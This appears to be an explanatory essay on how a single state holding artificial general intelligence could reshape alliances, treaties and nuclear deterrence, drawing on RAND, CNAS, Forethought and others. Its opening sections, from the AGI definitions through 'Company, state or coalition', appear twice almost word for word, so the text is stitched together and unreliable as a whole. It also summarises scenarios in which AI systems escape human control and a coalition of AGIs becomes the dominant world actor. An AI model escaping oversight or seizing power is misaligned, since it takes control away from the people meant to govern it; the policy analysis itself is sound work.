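# How a single AGI power would affect global governance, alliances and AI treaties

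## What a single AGI power would be, and how near the world is to one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single AGI power would be a state that has AGI, or controls the project that has it, while no rival does. American and European policy institutes now study what such a state could do to other states, and how it would affect international bodies, alliances and treaties. There is no exact precedent, though Britain's command of the sea and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb are partial ones. Whether such a power will ever exist is disputed.

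Definitions of AGI vary. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at AI systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a lower standard of human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A state could meet the CNAS standard well before it met RAND's, so two observers might disagree about whether a single AGI power existed. Superintelligence is a further step, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of the strongest claims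 about world politics concern superintelligence, though writers do not always say when they have moved from AGI to superintelligence.

Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than any other. Hegemony is leadership by a dominant state that sets and upholds rules which others largely follow. Either can exist without the other. The United States led a Western order after 1945 while the Soviet Union remained a formidable rival, and a state could in principle be far stronger than all others but have no willing followers. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all others if it chose to. That goes well beyond unipolarity. In the 1990s the United States had no peer, but it could hardly have dictated terms to Russia, which still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

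### Three degrees of lead

People who say that a country is "winning" in AI may mean leads of very different sizes. The smallest is a commercial lead of months, in which one country's companies sell better models than anyone else's and their rivals reach the same level later in the year. Such a lead earns money and some leverage (the American cut-off of foreign access to two AI models in June 2026 drew on a lead of this sort), but the companies have to win it again with every release. A lasting lead in economic and military use is larger. A state with this lead has put AI to work throughout its industry and armed forces, and others stay behind for years because they lack the chips, skills or models to do the same. The largest lead is a decisive strategic advantage.

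Evidence of a smaller lead does not establish a larger one. A top-ranked model adds to a state's wealth or force only if it does something valuable more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS makes this point and warns that converting AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable. Pavel and colleagues write that whoever develops and controls AGI or superintelligence could fundamentally reshape the global order. Later, in discussing a scenario in which the United States leads, they concede that nobody yet knows whether technical leadership brings a geopolitical advantage, since a "fast follower" might get the benefits too. Both statements may well be true, the first of a lasting lead and the second of a lead of months, so the first does not imply that whichever country finishes its model first will dominate.

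If AI progress continues at roughly its present pace, a lead of only a few months may never allow anyone to dominate. But Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how AI models could become able to do AI development themselves, improve rapidly, and widen the gap until the followers can never close it. Suppose, for illustration, that research ran ten times faster from the day AI systems took it over. A rival that reached that day four months after the leader would then be behind by forty months of progress at the old pace. On assumptions like these, some writers expect the first project to become, in effect, a world government. Segal is more careful and allows that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress.

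### Eight scenarios from RAND

A single AGI leader is one of several possible outcomes. In July 2025, Pavel and colleagues described eight scenarios after a literature review and 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. They sorted the scenarios by whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely, and by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. They chose the scenarios for their impact and assigned no probabilities, so the number of scenarios of each type doesn't indicate how likely that type is.

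"The New '90s" comes closest to a single American AGI power. American companies develop AGI in unusually close partnership with their government. The technology turns out to favour attack because it is much better at finding software weaknesses than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control and decides not to let it spread. Everyone else trails by more than a year in building AGI and by several years in using it. The US government decides who gets access and how to distribute the benefits.

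The single-power scenario requires three conditions. Export controls, tight security at the labs or the lack of a cheaper technical route must hold rivals back. AGI must not undermine the legitimacy of the state that owns it. The United States must also depend on other countries far less than in the scenarios with several developers. This last condition is far from being met, since a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

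In "Authoritarian Advantage", China prevails by deploying AGI widely, and who invented it first matters little. The Chinese government and its companies use AGI in commerce, surveillance and robotics and offer the results to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States at home. In "The AGI Coup", a few companies race ahead carelessly, their systems escape human control, and a coalition of AGIs becomes the dominant actor in world politics. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China sees an American lead growing, fears permanent decline and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan. The resulting war halts development.

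So even when one actor leads the development of AGI, only two of the four scenarios end with a state that has AGI and is in charge. A clear front-runner can lose control of its own technology or frighten a rival into stopping it.

The remaining four scenarios have several developers. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", the United States and its allies share the lead. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China reach rough parity. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI becomes so cheap that states, companies and private groups all have it. In "The Corked Bottle", an accident leads to a treaty restricting development, which both great powers quietly evade. Whether there is one leader or many depends largely on cost. If AGI requires enormous data centres, few can build it, and export controls on chips can reduce that number further. If a breakthrough makes it cheap, no one keeps a monopoly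 for long. Theft can also end a monopoly, because a trained model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model.

The RAND scenarios are mostly end states. CNAS arranges similar possibilities as four successive phases: the United States and China both pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it and the other does not, and finally both have it. In this sequence, a single AGI power is a temporary phase. If AGI arrives gradually or unobserved, the phases might blur together, and neither government could be sure which one it was in.

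### Company, state or coalition

A single AGI power could be a government running its own project, a company under a government's orders, or a coalition of states that pool their chips and money. Companies currently hold most of the resources. Industry's share of the performance of AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American AI investment in 2024. He also takes seriously the possibility that a company with superintelligence, acting on its own, might use cyberattacks, political influence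 or new weapons to seize power.

Still, the usual expectation is that a government would step in first. A company's data centres stand on a state's territory, use its electricity grid and fall under its laws, and that state has strong reason to use its authority over a technology that threatens to upset the military balance. This is how the government takes over in "The New '90s".

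## What a single AGI power would be, and how near the world is to one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single AGI power would be a state that has AGI, or controls the project that has it, while no rival does. American and European policy institutes now study what such a state could do to other states and how it would affect international bodies, alliances and treaties. Britain's command of the sea and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb are partial precedents, but there is no exact one. Scholars disagree about whether a single AGI power will ever exist.

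Definitions of AGI vary. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, requires a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) requires only that AI systems match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A state could meet the CNAS standard well before it met RAND's, so two observers might disagree about whether a single AGI power existed. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some of the strongest claims about world politics concern superintelligence,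 though writers do not always say when they have moved from AGI to superintelligence.

Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than any other. Hegemony is leadership by a dominant state that sets and upholds rules which others largely follow. Either can exist without the other. The United States led a Western order after 1945 while the Soviet Union remained a formidable rival, and a state could in principle be far stronger than all others yet have no followers. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others if it chose to. That goes well beyond unipolarity. In the 1990s the United States had no peer, but it could hardly have dictated terms to a Russia that still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

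### Three degrees of lead

People who say that a country is "winning" in AI may have leads of very different sizes in mind. The smallest is a commercial lead of months, in which one country's companies sell better models than anyone else's until their rivals catch up later in the year. This lead brings money and some leverage, but the companies have to win it again with every release. The American cut-off of foreign access to two AI models in June 2026 drew on a lead of this sort. A larger lead is a lasting one in economic and military use. A state with this lead has put AI to work throughout its industry and armed forces, and others stay behind for years because they lack the chips, skills or models to do the same. The largest lead is a decisive strategic advantage.

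A lead in model rankings does not establish a lead in wealth or force. A top-ranked model must still do something valuable, and do it cheaply enough to beat the alternatives, before it adds to either. CNAS makes this point and warns that converting AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable. Pavel and colleagues write that whoever develops and controls AGI or superintelligence could fundamentally reshape the global order. But in discussing a scenario in which the United States leads, they concede that it is unclear whether technical leadership brings a geopolitical advantage, since a "fast follower" might get the benefits too. Both statements may be true, the first of a lasting lead and the second of a lead of months. The claim about reshaping the global order may therefore not apply to a country just because it finishes its model first.

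If AI progress continues at roughly its present pace, a lead of a few months may never allow anyone to dominate. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes another possibility, in which AI models become able to do AI development themselves, improve rapidly, and widen the gap until followers can never close it. Suppose research ran ten times faster once AI systems took it over. When a rival reached that point four months after the leader, the leader would be ahead by forty months of progress at the old pace. On assumptions like these, some writers expect the first project to become, in effect, a world government. Segal is more cautious and allows that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress.

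### Eight scenarios from RAND

A single leader is one of several possible outcomes. Pavel and colleagues described eight scenarios in July 2025, after a literature review and 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. They sorted the scenarios by whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely, and by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. They chose the scenarios for their impact and attached no probabilities, so the number of scenarios of each type doesn't indicate how likely that type is.

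"The New '90s" comes closest to describing the United States as a single AGI power. American companies develop AGI in unusually close partnership with their government. AGI turns out to be much better at finding weaknesses in software than at fixing them, which favours attackers, so the government takes direct control of it and decides not to let it spread. Everyone else trails by more than a year in building AGI and by several years in putting it to use. The US government decides who gets access and how to distribute the benefits.

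The scenario depends on three demanding conditions. Export controls, tight security at the labs or the lack of another technical route must hold rivals back. AGI must not undermine the legitimacy of the state that owns it. And the United States must depend on other countries far less than it does in the scenarios with several developers. That is a long way from present conditions, since a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

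In the "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario, China comes out on top by deploying AGI, and who invented it first hardly matters. China uses AGI in commerce, surveillance and robotics and offers technology and investment to countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States at home. In "The AGI Coup", a few companies race ahead carelessly, their systems escape human control, and a coalition of AGIs becomes the dominant actor in world politics. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears permanent decline as the American lead grows, and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan. The conflict halts AGI development.

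Even when one actor leads AGI development, only two of the four scenarios end with a state that has AGI and is in charge. A clear front-runner can lose control of its technology or frighten a rival into stopping it.

The remaining four scenarios have several developers. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", the United States and its allies pull ahead together. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China reach rough parity. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI becomes so cheap that states, companies and private groups all have it. In "The Corked Bottle", an accident leads to a treaty restricting development, but both great powers quietly skirt it. Whether there is one leader or many depends largely on cost. If AGI requires enormous data centres, few can build it, and export controls on chips can reduce that number further. If a breakthrough makes it cheap, no one keeps a monopoly for long.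 A leader could also lose its monopoly through theft, because model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model with enough computing power.

The RAND scenarios are mostly end states. CNAS arranges similar possibilities into four successive phases: the United States and China both pursue AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. In this sequence, a single AGI power may be only a temporary stage. The phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or without being noticed, in which case neither government could be sure which phase it was in.

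### Company, state or coalition

A single AGI power could be a government running its own project, a company under a government's orders, or a coalition of states that pool their chips and money. At present, companies have most of the resources. Industry's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the field, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American AI investment in 2024. He also takes seriously the possibility that a company that answers to nobody might use superintelligence to seize power for itself through cyberattacks,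 political influence or new weapons.

Still, a government is usually expected to step in first. A company's data centres stand on some state's territory and fall under its laws, and a technology that threatens to upset the military balance gives that state a strong reason to use its authority. This calculation is central to "The New '90s". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal processes. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. The case for a government takeover therefore depends on believing that the lead would be large and that there is little time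 to act.

Segal concludes that the United States has not yet settled whether companies or the state should govern AI. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of the leading American labs, fits that conclusion. The two fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while still using its Claude model to support military operations in Iran. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party sets the direction in China, even if companies' interests do not always match its own. A Chinese AGI power would thus be a state from the beginning, while an American one might start as a company and come under state control at a date that outsiders could not determine.

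### The measured position in 2026

Segal calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. The United States leads China, but the size of the lead depends on what one measures.

The lead in model quality is a matter of months. Comparisons are usually between closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI scores both on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It put the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

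This gap is between open-weight and closed models, and only indirectly between China and the United States, though the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Individual scores show a similar pattern. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4. The uncertainty ranges for the Kimi and OpenAI models overlap, so no single comparison deserves much weight.

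Cyber skills bear more directly on military power, and the lag there is a little longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models four to seven months older. That lag is shorter than the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025. However, the technology news site The Decoder reported that when the institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities from the Chrome browser's V8 engine, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

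*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between leaders and followers by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting services that may degrade them. If the factor of two did apply to Epoch AI's figure, the lead would be nearly eight months instead of four, still less than a year.

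The American lead in computing power is far larger. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, is that 72% of all AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe hosts about 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15% in 2025, but it counted supercomputers, while the newer estimate tracks chips, so the two sets of figures cannot be used to infer a trend.

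Smuggling makes China's share of AI computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" (multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, and the highest would be most of it. Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips.

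A sevenfold advantage in chips has so far come with a lead of only months in models. Computing power may still matter more than that short lead suggests, because chips are needed to run models as well as to train them. A country that matches the leader's model four months later, with a seventh of the chips, cannot run nearly as many copies of it, and a lasting lead in economic and military use would have to come from running many copies. The United States has the chips for such a lead, but these figures do not establish that it has one, and they have almost no bearing on whether it has a decisive strategic advantage.

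Forecasts of when anyone will have AGI differ by decades. Segal reports that the views of many frontier lab leaders imply superintelligence is three to five years away. Negele and colleagues consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, "or potentially earlier". Pavel and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of machines automating all human tasks by 2047.

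## How a lead in AI turns into power over other states

To get its way with other governments, a government with the best AI in the world must turn its models and chips into goods they want, weapons they fear, or influence over what their citizens believe. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over AI systems, and downstream political effects. Each can reduce a state's power as well as increase it. Stokes calls his method informed speculation, and that describes most of the literature, although some of its claims can be checked against arithmetic and history.

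### Economic growth

A rich state can arm itself, lend money, open or close a large market and endure a long dispute. Even if AGI does valuable work cheaply, it gives the state that owns it this kind of power only if that state keeps much of the gains and rivals do not soon make the same gains.

The last condition matters more than one might expect, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a state produces 26% of world output, roughly the American share, and AGI lets it grow by 25% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. After ten years its economy is more than nine times as large, and its share of world output is about 71%. But if a rival of the same size follows the same path four months behind, the leader's economy is only about 8% larger than the rival's, because that is how much it grows in four months. The gap is still 8% after ten years. As long as growth is steady, the leader's percentage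 advantage over the rival depends on the length of the lag.

Growth of 25% a year is a bold assumption. RAND simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to an economy's annual growth. If the state in the example grew by 6.8% a year instead of 25%, it would have about a third of world output after ten years, which is a strong position but far from dominance.

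A short lag could still be decisive if growth kept accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that an economy with AGI and robots can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. In the essay's simplest model, output at time *t* is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. If one economy starts at twice the size of another, the smaller has only doubled by the time the larger reaches infinity. Physical limits would stop any real economy long before that, but a modest lead could become overwhelming before then without any hostile act by the leader.

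Forethought then considers trade, which its model leaves out. Because countries trade, the unit that grows is a trading bloc, and a state with a quarter of world output would fall behind the other three-quarters if they traded among themselves. The argument therefore requires a country or bloc with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that. Forethought estimates that the United States alone might reach about 70% if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain. A leader that cut off trade would also hurt itself, because no country can make everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. Forethought thinks a state might accept a few bad months or years in return for lasting dominance.

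Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader in AGI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep technology from reaching other countries. It finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that a leader could pull ahead in this way. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century because copying is easier than inventing. AGI might even help the followers, since its advice is worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American companies, for example, would compete to advise German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban American companies from making many profitable sales.

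A reader on the forum LessWrong replied to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. That may be right about research methods, but it is less convincing about robots, which any foreign buyer can take apart.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for RAND, combines these opposing forces in one model. It follows two economies and the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. The leader has a head start of three months to two years. After that, the gaps close if copying and diffusion are strong enough, and widen if the leader's advantages reinforce one another. The economies converged in about a fifth of 4,000 runs with randomly chosen parameters. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty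 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital moved. A longer head start produced larger gaps but hardly changed how often the economies converged.

These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions, so they should not be read as probabilities. In 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, he had assumed that a lead in technology makes itself grow, as it would if AI systems improved their successors. He drew the strength of this effect evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so roughly five runs in eight included it from the start. Of the runs without it, only about one in twenty reached a hundredfold gap, mostly because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. When the follower tried to stop the leader after a fivefold gap had opened, a medium-strength package of controls on chips and infrastructure prevented the hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of cases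 without self-improving technology, but in only 6% of cases with it. The economic route to dominance therefore depends mainly on whether AI speeds up AI research by more than rivals can copy.

### Influence over information

If people in other countries get their news, advice and schooling from one state's AI systems, that state might shape what they believe. It gains power this way only if foreigners adopt the systems, its government can steer what the systems tell users, and the users' own governments fail to notice or cannot switch to other systems. In response to this danger, Stokes recommends that the United States limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries alternatives that leave them free to make their own sovereign choices.

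A state with a lead in AI could also try to use it to persuade other states' leaders. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, expects a superhuman AI to be very persuasive to a person who has no help. But it also expects leaders to have their own AI advisers, which they would trust more and which would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. A state could probably get such an adviser without matching the leading state's best model, since spotting a misleading argument is often easier than inventing one.

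Propaganda can disrupt a society more easily than it can persuade one, but the ability to disrupt is also harder for one state to monopolise. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects AGI to help individuals and small groups run campaigns that spread distrust and make it harder for a society to act together. An open society that led in AI would also suffer from such campaigns. Making a foreign population distrustful does not give the leader a military base, a vote or a trade concession. A state that already has economic or military leverage could use propaganda to add to it, but propaganda alone seems a weak way to make a government obey.

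### Military capability

Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series on the race to superintelligence, uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology twenty or thirty years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's.

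A state needs more than an invention to win a war. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for drone swarms would still require factories and production processes, and people who disagree about how to use the drones would then have to make thousands of decisions. He also guesses that AGI would favour defenders once several states had it, because better surveillance and targeting make it more dangerous to cross open ground. But he accepts that the first state to exploit AGI could seize some territory from a weaker opponent, and that being able to disable the enemy's command systems while protecting its own would give it a great advantage for a time.

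Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that while nuclear deterrence lasts, even a very large lead in AI will not necessarily allow one state to dominate another completely. If AI undermined deterrence, one state might gain an unmatched power to threaten and coerce others. An article in Lawfare argues that the last nuclear-armed state could then dictate terms to the rest of the world, or demand tribute under threat of annihilation.

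### Whether AGI could end nuclear vulnerability

Fearon thinks this outcome unlikely. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so it does not need a strong army or a large economy to be safe from invasion. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its warheads make an invasion too dangerous, and the Kim family has kept them despite America's huge advantage in wealth and arms. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more about the outcome may outbid the stronger one.

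To escape this, an AGI power would need either a first strike that completely disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AGI could provide either. A rival can air-gap its command systems, keeping them off all outside networks, and encrypt its radio messages. It can also make choices at random. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can predict the result, because it has no way to get the information it would need. The effects of even a successful cyberattack on communications would probably wear off, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

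Nobody can rehearse such an operation. If the rival had 100 launchers and each attack on a launcher had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need each attack to have about a 99.99% chance of success. No test could establish that figure for an operation that will happen only once, against an enemy using decoys.

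A missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Since smugglers bring in large quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, Fearon sees no reason why they could not also bring in small nuclear devices and hide them near cities. Russia's worries about American missile defence already appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a fast nuclear-powered torpedo.

Aschenbrenner disagrees with almost all of this. He expects better sensors to find even today's quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces from inside the country, and robot factories to turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more detailed argument based on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence will always lose, but if AI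 engineers cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building more missiles no longer helps the rival. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

At these costs, the leader could afford projects that used to be far too expensive. Pimpale suggests that radar satellites could detect the wakes of moving submarines and find mobile launchers on land. Satellites with lasers would look for stationary submarines in clear weather, down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones would then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

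Pimpale's own figures imply a smaller saving. At the two American rocket companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, production accounts for 31% to 51% of spending, and the rest goes to research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects some savings from cheaper components and from the paperwork that makes up a large share of defence contracts, and he does not count on better robots.

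Missile defence looks even harder. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because it would have to spread them around the whole planet. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of missiles, 30,000 interceptors could stop fewer than twenty launched together from one place. Aschenbrenner envisages thousands of interceptors per missile, which would be enough, but he assumes that robot factories have already transformed the economy.

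Submarines are the weaker point in Fearon's case because they depend so heavily on staying hidden. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI systems able to locate them reliably could make a state less confident that it can retaliate. Fearon answers that states will adapt, for instance by moving submarines into large inland lakes, though he admits that adapting could itself be costly and dangerous.

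Fearon's argument depends on rivals seeing the danger in time and being able to afford a response, and on leaders refusing to risk their own cities on an untested plan. His critics' argument requires a lead of several years, a much cheaper arms industry, and a rival that cannot keep up while the leader launches large numbers of satellites. Those conditions might be met with a lead of five or ten years, at least against a small arsenal, but not with a lead of months. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly distinguishes between targets. It argues that the United States could probably not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use any delay to strengthen its forces. Russia has many warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might keep its deterrent and still decline into irrelevance. The smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to overwhelm.

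A leader in AI might also get around nuclear deterrence by making a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war, though the same essay points out that nobody can tell in advance which demand will go too far. Nuclear weapons protect a state's territory and regime better than its markets or influence abroad, and they don't protect a state that has neither its own arsenal nor a nuclear-armed protector. So even if Fearon is entirely right, a single AGI power could have great leverage over most of the world's governments.

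### Loss of control and politics at home

All these routes to power assume that the leading state's AI systems do what the state wants, which is an explicit assumption in Sytsma's model. If they don't, the state that has handed the most control of its armed forces, industry and research to AI has the most to lose. A serious accident would also give foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

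A short lead makes such a failure more likely. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, shares the concern. He thinks a government might have to delay for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could trust its systems, which it could do with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. A delay longer than the lead would erase it, so a small lead gives a state little power and a strong incentive to take risks.

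Domestic politics can also limit a government's ability to use its lead in AI abroad. The government has to keep public support while AGI changes how people earn a living, and Stokes recommends programmes to soften the effects so that societies do not break down. It must then persuade or compel its own companies to serve its foreign policy. Forethought doubts that the United States would try to outgrow everyone else, since it would have to exclude fellow democracies from trade and make Americans poorer for a time. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI systems would have fewer scruples and could block any sales it wanted. Aschenbrenner expects a dictator's robotic police and army to remove the threat of coups and rebellions. If they are right, governments that answer to the fewest people would be the most able to turn AGI into power over other states.

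### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how an AGI project might become a world government in practice, perhaps without anyone having planned it, if nothing got in the way. Whoever builds AGI must decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then quickly led to superintelligence, the board would control systems far more capable than anyone else's. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop them from developing superintelligence themselves. The board could still choose to share its power, for example by publishing the model, but no one could force it to.

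Forethought presents this argument as work in progress and does not claim that the scenario will happen. The argument requires the self-accelerating AI research that Segal describes, often called an intelligence explosion, to be fast, sustained and concentrated. If it is slow, other states have time to copy the technology or interfere. If it is fast but soon runs into limits, the leader gets only a brief advantage. And if the project depends on outsiders for anything essential, they can bargain. Forethought suggests that other countries might threaten war, or withhold parts that chipmakers need, until the leader gave them the model weights.

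At present the explosion would not be concentrated in one country. An American project would need Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, which both governments could use as leverage. A coalition that included the whole supply chain would be harder to restrain, so Forethought also cares about how such a coalition would govern itself. Forethought, too, expects a government to take over a private project before the company could rule the world.

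Nobody knows how fast an intelligence explosion would be or how long it would last, and Forethought is right that the evidence does not rule out an extreme one. But the argument also depends on the project keeping control of its systems and overcoming other states' nuclear weapons. Forethought suggests that superintelligence might disarm other powers or outmanoeuvre them politically. Fearon disputes this, so anyone who finds him persuasive should expect the first AGI project to be very powerful but unable to govern China or Russia.

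### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. If sole possession of a revolutionary weapon gives a state power over its rivals, that power should be visible in these four years.

The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. According to declassified American figures, the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948. Each weighed roughly five tons and took a large team about two days to assemble, and only some thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. It expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the country surrender.

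James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart Vyacheslav Molotov joked about the bomb and gave no ground on Romania or Bulgaria. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and in February 1948 the communists took power in Czechoslovakia. The Soviets did withdraw their troops from northern Iran in 1946, and they stopped pressing Turkey for bases on the Straits. American pressure probably helped in both cases, but there is little evidence that an atomic threat did. Harry Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have found no record of one.

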